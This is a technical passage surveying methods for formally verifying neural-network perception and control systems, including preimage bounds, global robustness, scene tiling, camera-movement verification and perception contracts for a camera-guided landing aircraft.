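*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that computes an outer approximation of the set of inputs that lead to given outputs. It picks a direction in the input space, such as the brightness of one pixel, and computes a lower limit on that quantity over the set. Each limit gives one flat side of the approximation. Finding the exact limit would require solving a mixed-integer program, so INVPROP relaxes the problem by enclosing each ReLU in a triangle, then computes a valid limit for the relaxed problem by gradient steps on a graphics processor.

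An ordinary verifier derives each neuron's range from the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, which can narrow the ranges in earlier layers. Those narrower ranges tighten the relaxation, and the algorithm repeats its pass through the layers until the ranges stop improving.

Suppose INVPROP searches the two-pixel network's domain for inputs with an output of 0.6 or more. Without the output condition, z₁ can be anything from −1 to 3. A first pass with the condition raises its lower limit to −0.09, and this narrower range means x₂ must be at least 0.27. A second pass shows that the first ReLU is always on, which raises the lower limit on x₂ to its exact value of 0.3. By symmetry, an output of −0.6 or less requires an x₂ of at most −0.3. Every input between these limits is acceptable, so the tolerance at (1, 0) is 0.3, the full safe radius.

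Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP mainly on small controllers. In one test, a network steered an object described by its position and velocity, and the task was to enclose all states from which the object would hit an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP took 18 seconds and produced an enclosure 1.46 times as large as the true set. An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds and produced an enclosure about 4,000 times as large as the true set.

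A convex enclosure fits poorly when the set is not convex. For a network that recognises whether a point in the plane resembles its training data, a single INVPROP enclosure was 4.39 times the size of the true set. Dividing the domain into four parts and enclosing the set in each reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. Solving the mixed-integer programs for the undivided domain took 26 minutes and gave a ratio of 1.47, so most of the initial excess came from the relaxation rather than the convex shape.

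The paper uses its largest network, an object detector with 167,000 neurons, only in a forward check. The output condition in that check is that the bound is violated, so INVPROP narrows the search to inputs that could be counterexamples. Adding INVPROP to the verifier α,β-CROWN raised the number of difficult cases proved from 48 to 54, out of 116. A bisection can benefit from the same addition without computing a preimage. For preimages with many inputs, Kotha and colleagues expect the method to work best with simple boxes, and they warn that dividing the input domain may not scale.

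### PREMAP2: filling the set from inside

Björklund and colleagues developed PREMAP2, a faster version of an earlier tool called PREMAP. Both tools can compute inner and outer approximations. Computing an inner approximation takes five steps.

1. The user chooses an input domain and writes the permitted outputs as linear inequalities. For a distance estimate these are s + η − f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x) − s + η ≥ 0.
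2. The program computes a linear lower bound on the left side of each inequality. Wherever all these bounds are at least zero, the input must be acceptable, which gives a first polyhedron.
3. It runs the network on random inputs to estimate what share of the acceptable volume the polyhedron covers.
4. If the share is below a threshold, usually 0.9, it splits the domain on one unstable ReLU and computes new bounds for each part. Later splits go to the part with the most uncovered volume.
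5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the share reaches the threshold or the time runs out.

The polyhedra found so far are a valid inner approximation at any moment, so stopping early costs only coverage.

In the two-pixel domain, both ReLUs are unstable at first. The best linear bounds guarantee that an input is acceptable if 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ ≥ 0.15 and 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ ≥ 0.15. At (1, 0) the margin is 0.1 and the weights' absolute values add up to 2, so the tolerance is 0.1/2 = 0.05.

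| Stage | Acceptable area covered | Share of the total | Tolerance at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.28 | 22% | 0.05 |
| Split on the first ReLU | 0.80 | 62% | 0.05 |
| Further split on the second ReLU | 1.29 | 100% | 0.30 |

The first split nearly triples the coverage but leaves the tolerance unchanged, because the new area lies above (1, 0) and the old lower boundary remains. An engineer who wants a tolerance for one image should therefore stop splitting when the ball around that image is large enough, regardless of the coverage.

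The part where the first ReLU is off needs no second split. There x₁ + x₂ is negative, so x₁ is below 1 and x₂ is below 0, which means the second ReLU is always on. Unlike PREMAP, PREMAP2 finds such consequences by passing the split condition back to earlier layers. It also draws new samples when a part contains too few, and chooses to split the ReLU whose relaxation appears to cause the most error. In the tests, this better choice of ReLU brought the largest speed-up.

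The program proves that each polyhedron contains only acceptable inputs, but it estimates the coverage by sampling. With 2,000 samples, the 90 per cent confidence interval was less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

The image tests used classifiers, so an input was acceptable if the predicted class stayed the same. The photographs measured 32 by 32 pixels. The fully connected network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons, and the convolutional network had three convolutional layers, the first with 28,800 ReLUs. The next table gives the results for inner approximations on traffic signs, with ten minutes per case. A case counts as complete when the estimated coverage reaches 0.9, and as hard if at least one method had to split. ProbSpec is the branch-and-bound method that bounded the share of forbidden collision-avoidance advice.

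| Method | Network | Completed, all cases | Completed, hard cases | Average time, all cases (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | Fully connected | 50% | 32% | 310 |
| PREMAP | Convolutional | 36% | 30% | 392 |
| PREMAP2 | Fully connected | 85% | 79% | 109 |
| PREMAP2 | Convolutional | 70% | 68% | 204 |
| ProbSpec | Fully connected | 29% | 4% | 396 |
| ProbSpec | Convolutional | 13% | 5% | 488 |

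ProbSpec splits the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, which works poorly when there are many inputs. Outer approximations were easier for PREMAP2, which completed 94 per cent of them for both networks. Many were trivial because nearly every pattern in the patch left the class unchanged, so the whole domain was already a close enough enclosure.

In all of these cases, only a rectangular patch of the photograph, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, could change. The patch makes up at most 3.5 per cent of the image, but its pixels can take any colour, which suits a sticker on a sign. The tests do not include a perturbation ball, which lets all 3,072 colour values change by a small amount.

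A completed case also does not prove that the network withstands the patch. Up to about 10 per cent of the acceptable volume remains uncovered, and the patch may allow patterns that change the class. In a patch with 108 colour values, cutting 0.1 per cent off the range of each value removes 10 per cent of the volume, so a coverage of 0.9 can leave out either very little or an important group of images.

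The approach is more useful for showing where a disturbance matters. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4-by-4 patch across an image of a speed-limit sign and estimated the share of patterns that left the class unchanged. The share dipped slightly near the digit 5, and the approximation was harder to compute there, probably because other speed-limit signs differ only in that digit. The domain can also have an irregular shape. To imitate a sunbeam on a stop sign, they let the pixels in a rough triangle become brighter but not darker.

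### RF-ProVe: boxes with a statistical guarantee

If the described set can include a small share of unacceptable inputs, sampling can replace the linear bounds. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RF-ProVe. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs, labels each as acceptable or not, and trains many shallow decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the domain into boxes by comparing individual input variables with thresholds. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that contain only acceptable samples, then tests those with too few samples on new random inputs.

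The number of samples per box follows from a short calculation. If less than a share R of a box is acceptable, n independent samples will all be acceptable with a probability below Rⁿ. To keep this probability below p, the method needs

n = ln p / ln R

samples. With R = 0.995 and p = 0.001, that is 1,379. A box that passes is then at least 99.5 per cent acceptable, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Since this confidence applies to each box separately, the chance that at least one box falls short grows with the number of boxes.

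The next table compares RF-ProVe with three other methods. The exact method comes from earlier work on collision avoidance. ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions*, is a sampling method that keeps splitting a box until all its samples give the same result. Dubinsrejoin is a flight-control task.

| Task | Method | Polyhedra | Share covered | Wrong inputs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
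| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The comparison uses the original PREMAP, so it doesn't show how RF-ProVe would perform against PREMAP2. Without the test on new samples, the share of wrong inputs on Dubinsrejoin rose from 0.3 to 3.4 per cent.

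Because half a per cent of an RF-ProVe box may be unacceptable, the box is not strictly an inner approximation. The unacceptable inputs may lie right next to the image of interest, so a ball inside the box is not a proved tolerance. Random samples are also poor at finding the worst case when there are many pixels, as the network that averages 784 pixels showed. Marzari and colleagues ran no image tests, partly because boxes in pixel space are hard to interpret. The number of samples required by their coverage theorem also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem is impractical for a camera image.

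Approximate sets are safer as a guide for further work. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind to find regions where a network wrongly classifies dangerous states as safe. The method checks each sampled state and retrains the network on the real errors. A formal verifier then provides the final guarantee, so an inaccurate box can waste time but cannot make the result unsafe.

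### From the estimate back to the true state

A controller needs a different inverse while the system is running, one that maps an estimate, such as a distance of 12 metres, to the true distances that could have produced it. The result is again a set, because fog, glare or a delayed image can lead to the same estimate at different distances. This set is described by a few physical quantities instead of thousands of pixels, so a program can learn it from recorded pairs of estimates and true values. This set gives no input tolerance, but it can replace a fixed error bound η with one that depends on the current estimate.

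*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) calls such a mapping an inverse perception contract. The paper uses a small neural network that takes the estimate and the state of a quadcopter and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position of a landing pad. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because one that filled the room would always contain the true position but would be useless.

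They trained it on 5,000 measurements. The perception program was ordinary software that locates a printed marker in the camera image, and its errors came mainly from a time lag between the camera and the system that tracked the quadcopter. In test flights, the true position lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19 per cent of measurements, but each test had only about 300 measurements, too few to estimate such a low rate precisely. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera lag without retraining, the rate rose step by step to 11.05 per cent. The learned set is therefore valid only for the conditions in its training data.

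For landing, the quadcopter used a measurement only if the ellipsoid fit inside a 10 by 10 by 5 centimetre box. Otherwise it flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that used every estimate succeeded in one.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. The method starts from a perception contract, which gives the possible estimates for each true state, and learns its preimage, the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate. It builds this set by repeatedly sampling a Bayesian neural network, which gives a different output each time because its weights are random variables.

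The controller then acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were the true one. If the possible distances to the car ahead range from 9 to 14 metres, for example, the controller brakes as if the distance were 9 metres. This keeps the car safe as long as the set contains the true state and any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

Miao and colleagues combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect estimates, the car was safe in all of them. With estimates from two common vision networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction restored safety in 33 of the 45 and kept the nine safe. Journeys with the correction took 2.8 per cent longer on average, so the car did not stay safe by simply stopping.

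The other 12 scenarios failed because the learned set did not always contain the true state. When the true state was missing, the controller chose its action for the worst state in the wrong set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same controller, while another controller was safe in all 15 of its previously unsafe scenarios. This suggests that some controllers can withstand an occasional miss.

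## From one image to a whole operating range

A safe radius δ* applies to one image, but a camera on a moving car keeps producing new ones, so a sensor specification needs a tolerance that holds for all of them. In the two-pixel network with s = 0 and η = 0.6, the safe radius at (a, 0) is 0.3 if a ≥ 0 and 0.3 + |a|/2 if a < 0. Test images at a = −10, −5 and −1 would give a smallest radius of 0.8, but a disturbance of that size at a = 1 can cause an error of 1.6, which exceeds η.

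Adding test images can lower the smallest radius but never raise it, and testing more of them still proves nothing about the images in between. On the digit networks of Bosman and colleagues, where some radii were multiples of others, a few unusual images can determine the smallest radius. The car could instead compute a new radius for each image as it arrives, but Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that verifiers are too slow for this in most systems.

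### One bound for every pair of nearby inputs

Global robustness replaces the single image with a whole set X of inputs. A network has this property for a disturbance δ and a shift Δ if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Δ

for every two inputs x and x′ in X whose pixels differ by at most δ. If the nominal error never exceeds e₀ anywhere in X, any δ whose shift Δ is at most η − e₀ is a valid tolerance for the whole set. Bisection still works, because a larger δ only adds more pairs. Dividing by a Lipschitz constant gives a tolerance of this kind too, though usually a small one.

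A local check fixes x and varies only x′, whereas a global check has to vary both. The usual approach is to analyse two copies of the network side by side. For the small network from the first section, ReLU(h₁ − h₂), suppose both pixels may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.1. The true largest shift is 0.2, which occurs where both hidden neurons are on and the output is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Bounding each copy separately loses the information that the two inputs are close together. It shows only that each output lies between 0 and 1.5, which would allow a shift as large as 1.5.

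Wang and colleagues keep this information by adding a variable for the difference between the two copies at every neuron. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. In the example, each hidden neuron's input differs by at most 0.15 between the copies, so its output does too, and the final shift is at most 0.3. A linear relaxation of the differences lowers this limit to 0.275. The exact global tolerance for a shift of 0.15 is 0.075, which is smaller than the safe radius of 0.12 at (0, 0) because the network is steeper elsewhere in the square.

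On networks that predict cars' fuel consumption, their limits were 13 to 40 per cent above the true shift wherever an exact method could compute it. Neither of the two exact methods they tried finished within 24 hours on a network with 64 hidden neurons. Their method took 3.5 hours on a digit network with 5,824 hidden neurons, and its limits were up to 2.9 times the largest shift an attack found.

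### Global results from 2026

A classifier cannot assign the same class to every pair of nearby inputs, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) therefore consider only confident classifications. The asymmetric version of their property applies when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs, and the symmetric version only when it is confident about both. A distance estimate has no class boundaries, so the original property can hold for it without such exceptions.

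Their tool, TwoSafe, represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of directions, each scaled by a number that can vary between −1 and 1. For a pixel between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the two copies share a value between 0.05 and 0.95, and each can independently add or subtract up to 0.05. This describes exactly the pairs in the permitted range that differ by at most 0.1.

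If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the set on the shared value. This produces two overlapping ranges for the pixel, 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, and keeps every pair. Cutting the pixel's range at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

The table gives selected results, with times in seconds and a two-hour limit. A number alone means TwoSafe proved the property.

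| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | δ | Confidence above | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | 58 |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 38 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | 6,914 |
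| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 | 146 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 |

The earlier method for this property had handled networks with at most 15 ReLUs. The activity network is the largest in the table but often the fastest to verify, perhaps because its training penalised large weights, which tends to help verifiers. The disturbances are small, however. The network's inputs run from −1 to 1, so a δ of 0.001 is a two-thousandth of the range, which on a camera image would be about an eighth of a brightness step.

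Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly check how much an output shifts, as a perception network requires, in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. Their tool, SABRE, starts from an existing relaxation and splits on whether a neuron's value is higher in the first copy of the network or the second. The relaxation alone settled 115 of 817 problems, and splitting settled another 204. For traffic signs, the two together settled 42 of 117 problems, with time limits of half an hour to two hours.

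On the image networks, though, their set X contains only images within a few brightness steps of one image, at most 12/256 for digits and colour photographs. This covers much less than an operating range. A box that contained every road scene would also contain vast numbers of noise images, and a global bound would have to hold for those too.

### Tiling the states of the world

Another approach starts from the scenes the camera can capture. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) describes the operating range as a set of world states, together with an observation process that gives the images each state can produce. Its method, Tiler, bounds the network's error on all of those images in five steps.

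1. Divide the states into small tiles that together cover the whole range.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest true value, l and u.
3. Compute a box in pixel space that contains every image the tile can produce.
4. Use a verifier to find limits l′ and u′ on the network's output over that box.
5. The error on the tile is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. The largest such number over all tiles bounds the error for the whole range.

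For example, if the true distance in a tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1 metres and the estimate lies between 9.8 and 10.5 metres, the error is at most 0.5 metres.

Yang and Rinard tested this on a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from images of a simulated road. Each image has 32 by 32 grey pixels. The offset ranges over 80 length units, or about 4 metres, and the angle over 120 degrees. They divided this range into 960,000 tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees and solved four optimization problems for each tile, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

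| Quantity | Proved bound on the error | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (length units) | 12.66 | 9.12 |
| Angle (degrees) | 7.13 | 4.08 |

The offset bound is about 63 centimetres, which is large for a car in a lane. The sampled value shows that most of this is the network's own error. For 99 per cent of the states, the offset bound is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. An engineer with an η of 2.65 could exclude the remaining 1 per cent of states from the operating range or retrain the network for them.

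Tiler proves a limit on the nominal error for every state, which the study of the car-following camera did not. To derive an input tolerance, one can widen every box by δ on each side before the fourth step and bisect on δ. Ten checks at 15 hours each would take more than six days, and wider boxes would take longer to check because they have more unstable ReLUs. A failed check can stop early, at the first tile with a real counterexample.

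Smaller tiles give tighter bounds because the true value varies less within each tile and the box contains fewer images that the camera cannot produce. They can also reduce total solving time, which Yang and Rinard found was lowest at a tile size of 0.2. Larger tiles meant fewer problems to solve, but each problem was so much harder that the total time increased.

The number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the scene. Adding a third quantity with 800 steps, such as camera height, would increase the computing time from 15 hours to about 500 days on the same computers.

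The proof also covers only the scene model. In this case study, the road is flat, its lines have fixed brightness, the sky is black, and there are no shadows or other cars. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide whether a given image could come from the model, but a program can check whether the image lies in one of the boxes. If it does, the network's output lies within the limits already computed for that box. Otherwise, the proof does not apply.

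### Better models of the scene and sensor

*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) avoids the tiles by writing the sensor model and the network into one mixed-integer program. The program searches over the state, the sensor noise and the resulting measurement together for the largest difference between the estimated and true states. Curved functions in the sensor model, such as squares and square roots, need upper and lower bounds made of straight segments.

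In their introductory example, a robot estimates its position in a room from its distances to two beacons. The error is at most 3.95 feet in one direction and 3.96 feet in the other, provided the noise in each measurement stays within three standard deviations. Both stay within that limit 99.46 per cent of the time if the noise follows the assumed normal distribution. The noise limit is an input tolerance, so an engineer could use bisection to find the largest acceptable value. But this network has only two inputs, and a program that describes a camera scene would need a formula for every pixel.

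*Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes a lower and an upper limit for each pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and angles, which is what Tiler's third step requires. The scene is a Gaussian splat model, a large collection of soft coloured blobs that reproduces a real place. The method handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and was 2 to 14 times as fast as the only earlier method, which used scenes made of flat surfaces. A guarantee based on it would cover a much more realistic road, but would still apply only to the modelled road.

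### Camera angle, blur and fog

Many real disturbances are hard to describe as a limit on each pixel. If a camera turns slightly and a sharp edge moves by one pixel, some pixels may change from black to white, the largest change possible. A per-pixel limit loose enough to allow this change allows every other image too. A more useful measure is the disturbance's physical strength θ, such as an angle in degrees, the width of a blur or the density of fog. The disturbed image is then x(θ), and the engineer wants to find the largest safe θ.

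As with the perturbation ball, each check in a bisection must cover all strengths from 0 to θ. A path through the inputs of the two-pixel network gives an example:

x(θ) = (1 − 2θ, θ)

The path starts at (1, 0), with s = 0 and η = 0.6 as before. The two hidden neurons receive 1 − θ and 1 − 3θ. Up to θ = 1/3, both are on and the error is 2θ. After that, the second neuron is off and the error is 1 − θ, which falls back to 0 at θ = 1.

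| Strength θ | Error at θ | Largest error from 0 to θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

A search that tests only the end points accepts θ = 0.5 and then θ = 1, which wrongly suggests that the network tolerates the disturbance at full strength. The error exceeds 0.6 between θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.4. The values in the last column never decrease, so bisection on them converges to the true limit of 0.3.

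Along a straight path like this one, a ReLU network's output is made of straight segments, and the largest error is at an end of the path or at a point where a neuron switches on or off. A program can follow the segments from θ = 0 and stop where the error first exceeds η. The simplest model of fog is such a path, because it mixes every pixel with the same grey in a proportion θ. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic model also needs the distance to each point in the scene.

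If several disturbances occur together, such as turning and fog, the sets of disturbances must still be nested. One way to ensure this is to fix the ratio between the limits and bisect on a common factor. The resulting limits can depend on the ratio chosen, since a camera that stays straight may tolerate more fog.

### Verifying camera movement

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks against camera movements. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a runway. It gives the point in the original image that each pixel corresponds to after the camera moves, so the pixel's brightness is a known function of θ.

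Their program places straight segments above and below this curve. It then shifts the segments until they are certain to enclose the curve, using a limit on how fast the curve can change. A verifier receives the segments as functions of θ and so retains the information that all pixels result from the same movement. Tiler's boxes lose this information because they let each pixel vary independently.

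Each check covers an interval that starts at zero, such as 0 to 5 degrees, so each larger interval contains the smaller ones. The intervals run in only one direction, so a camera mount that can twist either way needs a check for each direction. The table shows the percentage of 100 test images for which the program proved that the class stays the same.

| Movement | Range | Digits | Colour photographs | Traffic signs |
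|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Along x | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Along y | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Along z | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |
| Total timeouts | | 0 | 2 | 178 |

The zeros for traffic signs look worse than they are, because 178 checks ended without an answer. Some of the other failures may be false alarms, since the segments also include images that no camera movement produces. Durand and colleagues still consider the sign networks fragile, because earlier tests had found them weak against ordinary pixel changes too. They also tested whether the black borders that appear when an image shifts caused the failures, but filling the borders with reflected image content did not change the result.

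When the yaw check on digits was repeated with different ranges, the proved share was 76 per cent for 1 degree, 57 per cent for 3 degrees, 25 per cent for 5 degrees and zero for 10 degrees. The provable tolerance therefore varies between images. An average image tolerates a few degrees, but a specification for all 100 images would have to be below 1 degree, and it would still not be proved for any other image.

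Durand and colleagues also tested a network that pilots can use to check whether the runway is visible. It had not been trained for robustness. They could certify only 16 per cent of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. When the camera only rotates, the method's formula holds for any scene. Otherwise, the method assumes a flat scene in which nothing moves in front of anything else.

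### Error bounds that depend on the state

All of these methods compare the error with a single η, although a network may be accurate in some states and poor in others. A controller can make use of this if the error bound varies with the state. Dean and colleagues derive such a bound from the distance to the training data. If the network's error at a training state s_d is e_d, and the error changes by at most S per unit of distance, then the error at a nearby state s is at most

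e_d + S‖s − s_d‖

For example, if the error is 0.3 metres at a training distance of 12 metres and S = 0.1, an η of 0.5 metres holds between 10 and 14 metres. The controller must keep the car within the region that such intervals cover. Dean and colleagues estimate S from densely sampled states and add a margin, which is valid only under assumptions about how smoothly the error varies.

A perception contract generalizes such a bound by giving a set of possible estimates for each true state. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) require that the actual estimates lie in these sets in every permitted environment, such as at every permitted level of daylight, and that the machine be safe whichever estimates from the sets the controller receives. Larger sets make the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

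If no contract meets both conditions, the DaRePC algorithm narrows the set of permitted environments. It starts with a range of initial states, a range of environments and one nominal environment in which the system is known to work from at least one initial state.

1. Sample states and environments, run the perception system on them, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates.
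2. Compute all the states the machine might reach from the initial states if its estimates obey the contract.
3. If these states always stay within the safety requirement, accept this group of initial states.
4. If at some moment they all lie outside the requirement, stop and report a counterexample.
5. If only some of them leave it, split the initial states in two, remove environments where perception is poor, fit a new contract and return to step 2.

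The algorithm stops and reports success when it has no groups of initial states left to check. Li and colleagues prove that it always stops if two conditions hold. First, the contract and the computed states must become exact as the environments shrink to the nominal one. Second, the system must satisfy or violate the requirement by some margin, since the algorithm could keep splitting forever on a borderline system.

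### The landing aircraft

Li and colleagues applied DaRePC to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres above the ground. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink along the approach. The environments vary in ambient brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2, and in sun angle, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

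They wanted at least 90 per cent of the estimates to obey the contract, with 99.9 per cent confidence. This required a measured share of at least 91 per cent on about 34,000 samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds of narrowing, the algorithm found a contract and a set of environments for which the computed states stayed inside the boxes. Of the sampled estimates, 92.4 per cent obeyed the contract.

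The set of permitted environments has an irregular shape. The algorithm removed much of the range where brightness was below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a patch at nearly normal brightness and sun angles between 0.25 and 0.4 radians, where glare hides the runway points. At the same sun angles, a dim ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable because the sun compensated for the low ambient light. Bisection on a range around the nominal environment could not have included this dim region without also including the glare or the dark conditions.

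In 30 random simulations within the permitted environments, the aircraft always met the requirement, and 98.6 per cent of the estimates satisfied the contract. In the removed environments, it violated the requirement in eight of 10 simulations. From a second range of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample after splitting the states five times and narrowing the environments eight times, and all 30 simulations from that range failed.

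The safety proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but some did not, even in the successful simulations. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so on average about 14 were outside the contract. One of the 30 flights left the set of states the analysis had computed. That flight still met the requirement, but the proof did not guarantee that it would. The 90 per cent figure also applies only if operating conditions follow the same distribution as the samples.

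In a second study, of a drone flying through gates, the contract was weaker because perception was less reliable. Li and colleagues aimed for a contract that contained only 70 per cent of the estimates, and the final one contained 72.4 per cent. All 20 simulations within the permitted range of fog and light were safe, while 19 of 20 outside it failed.
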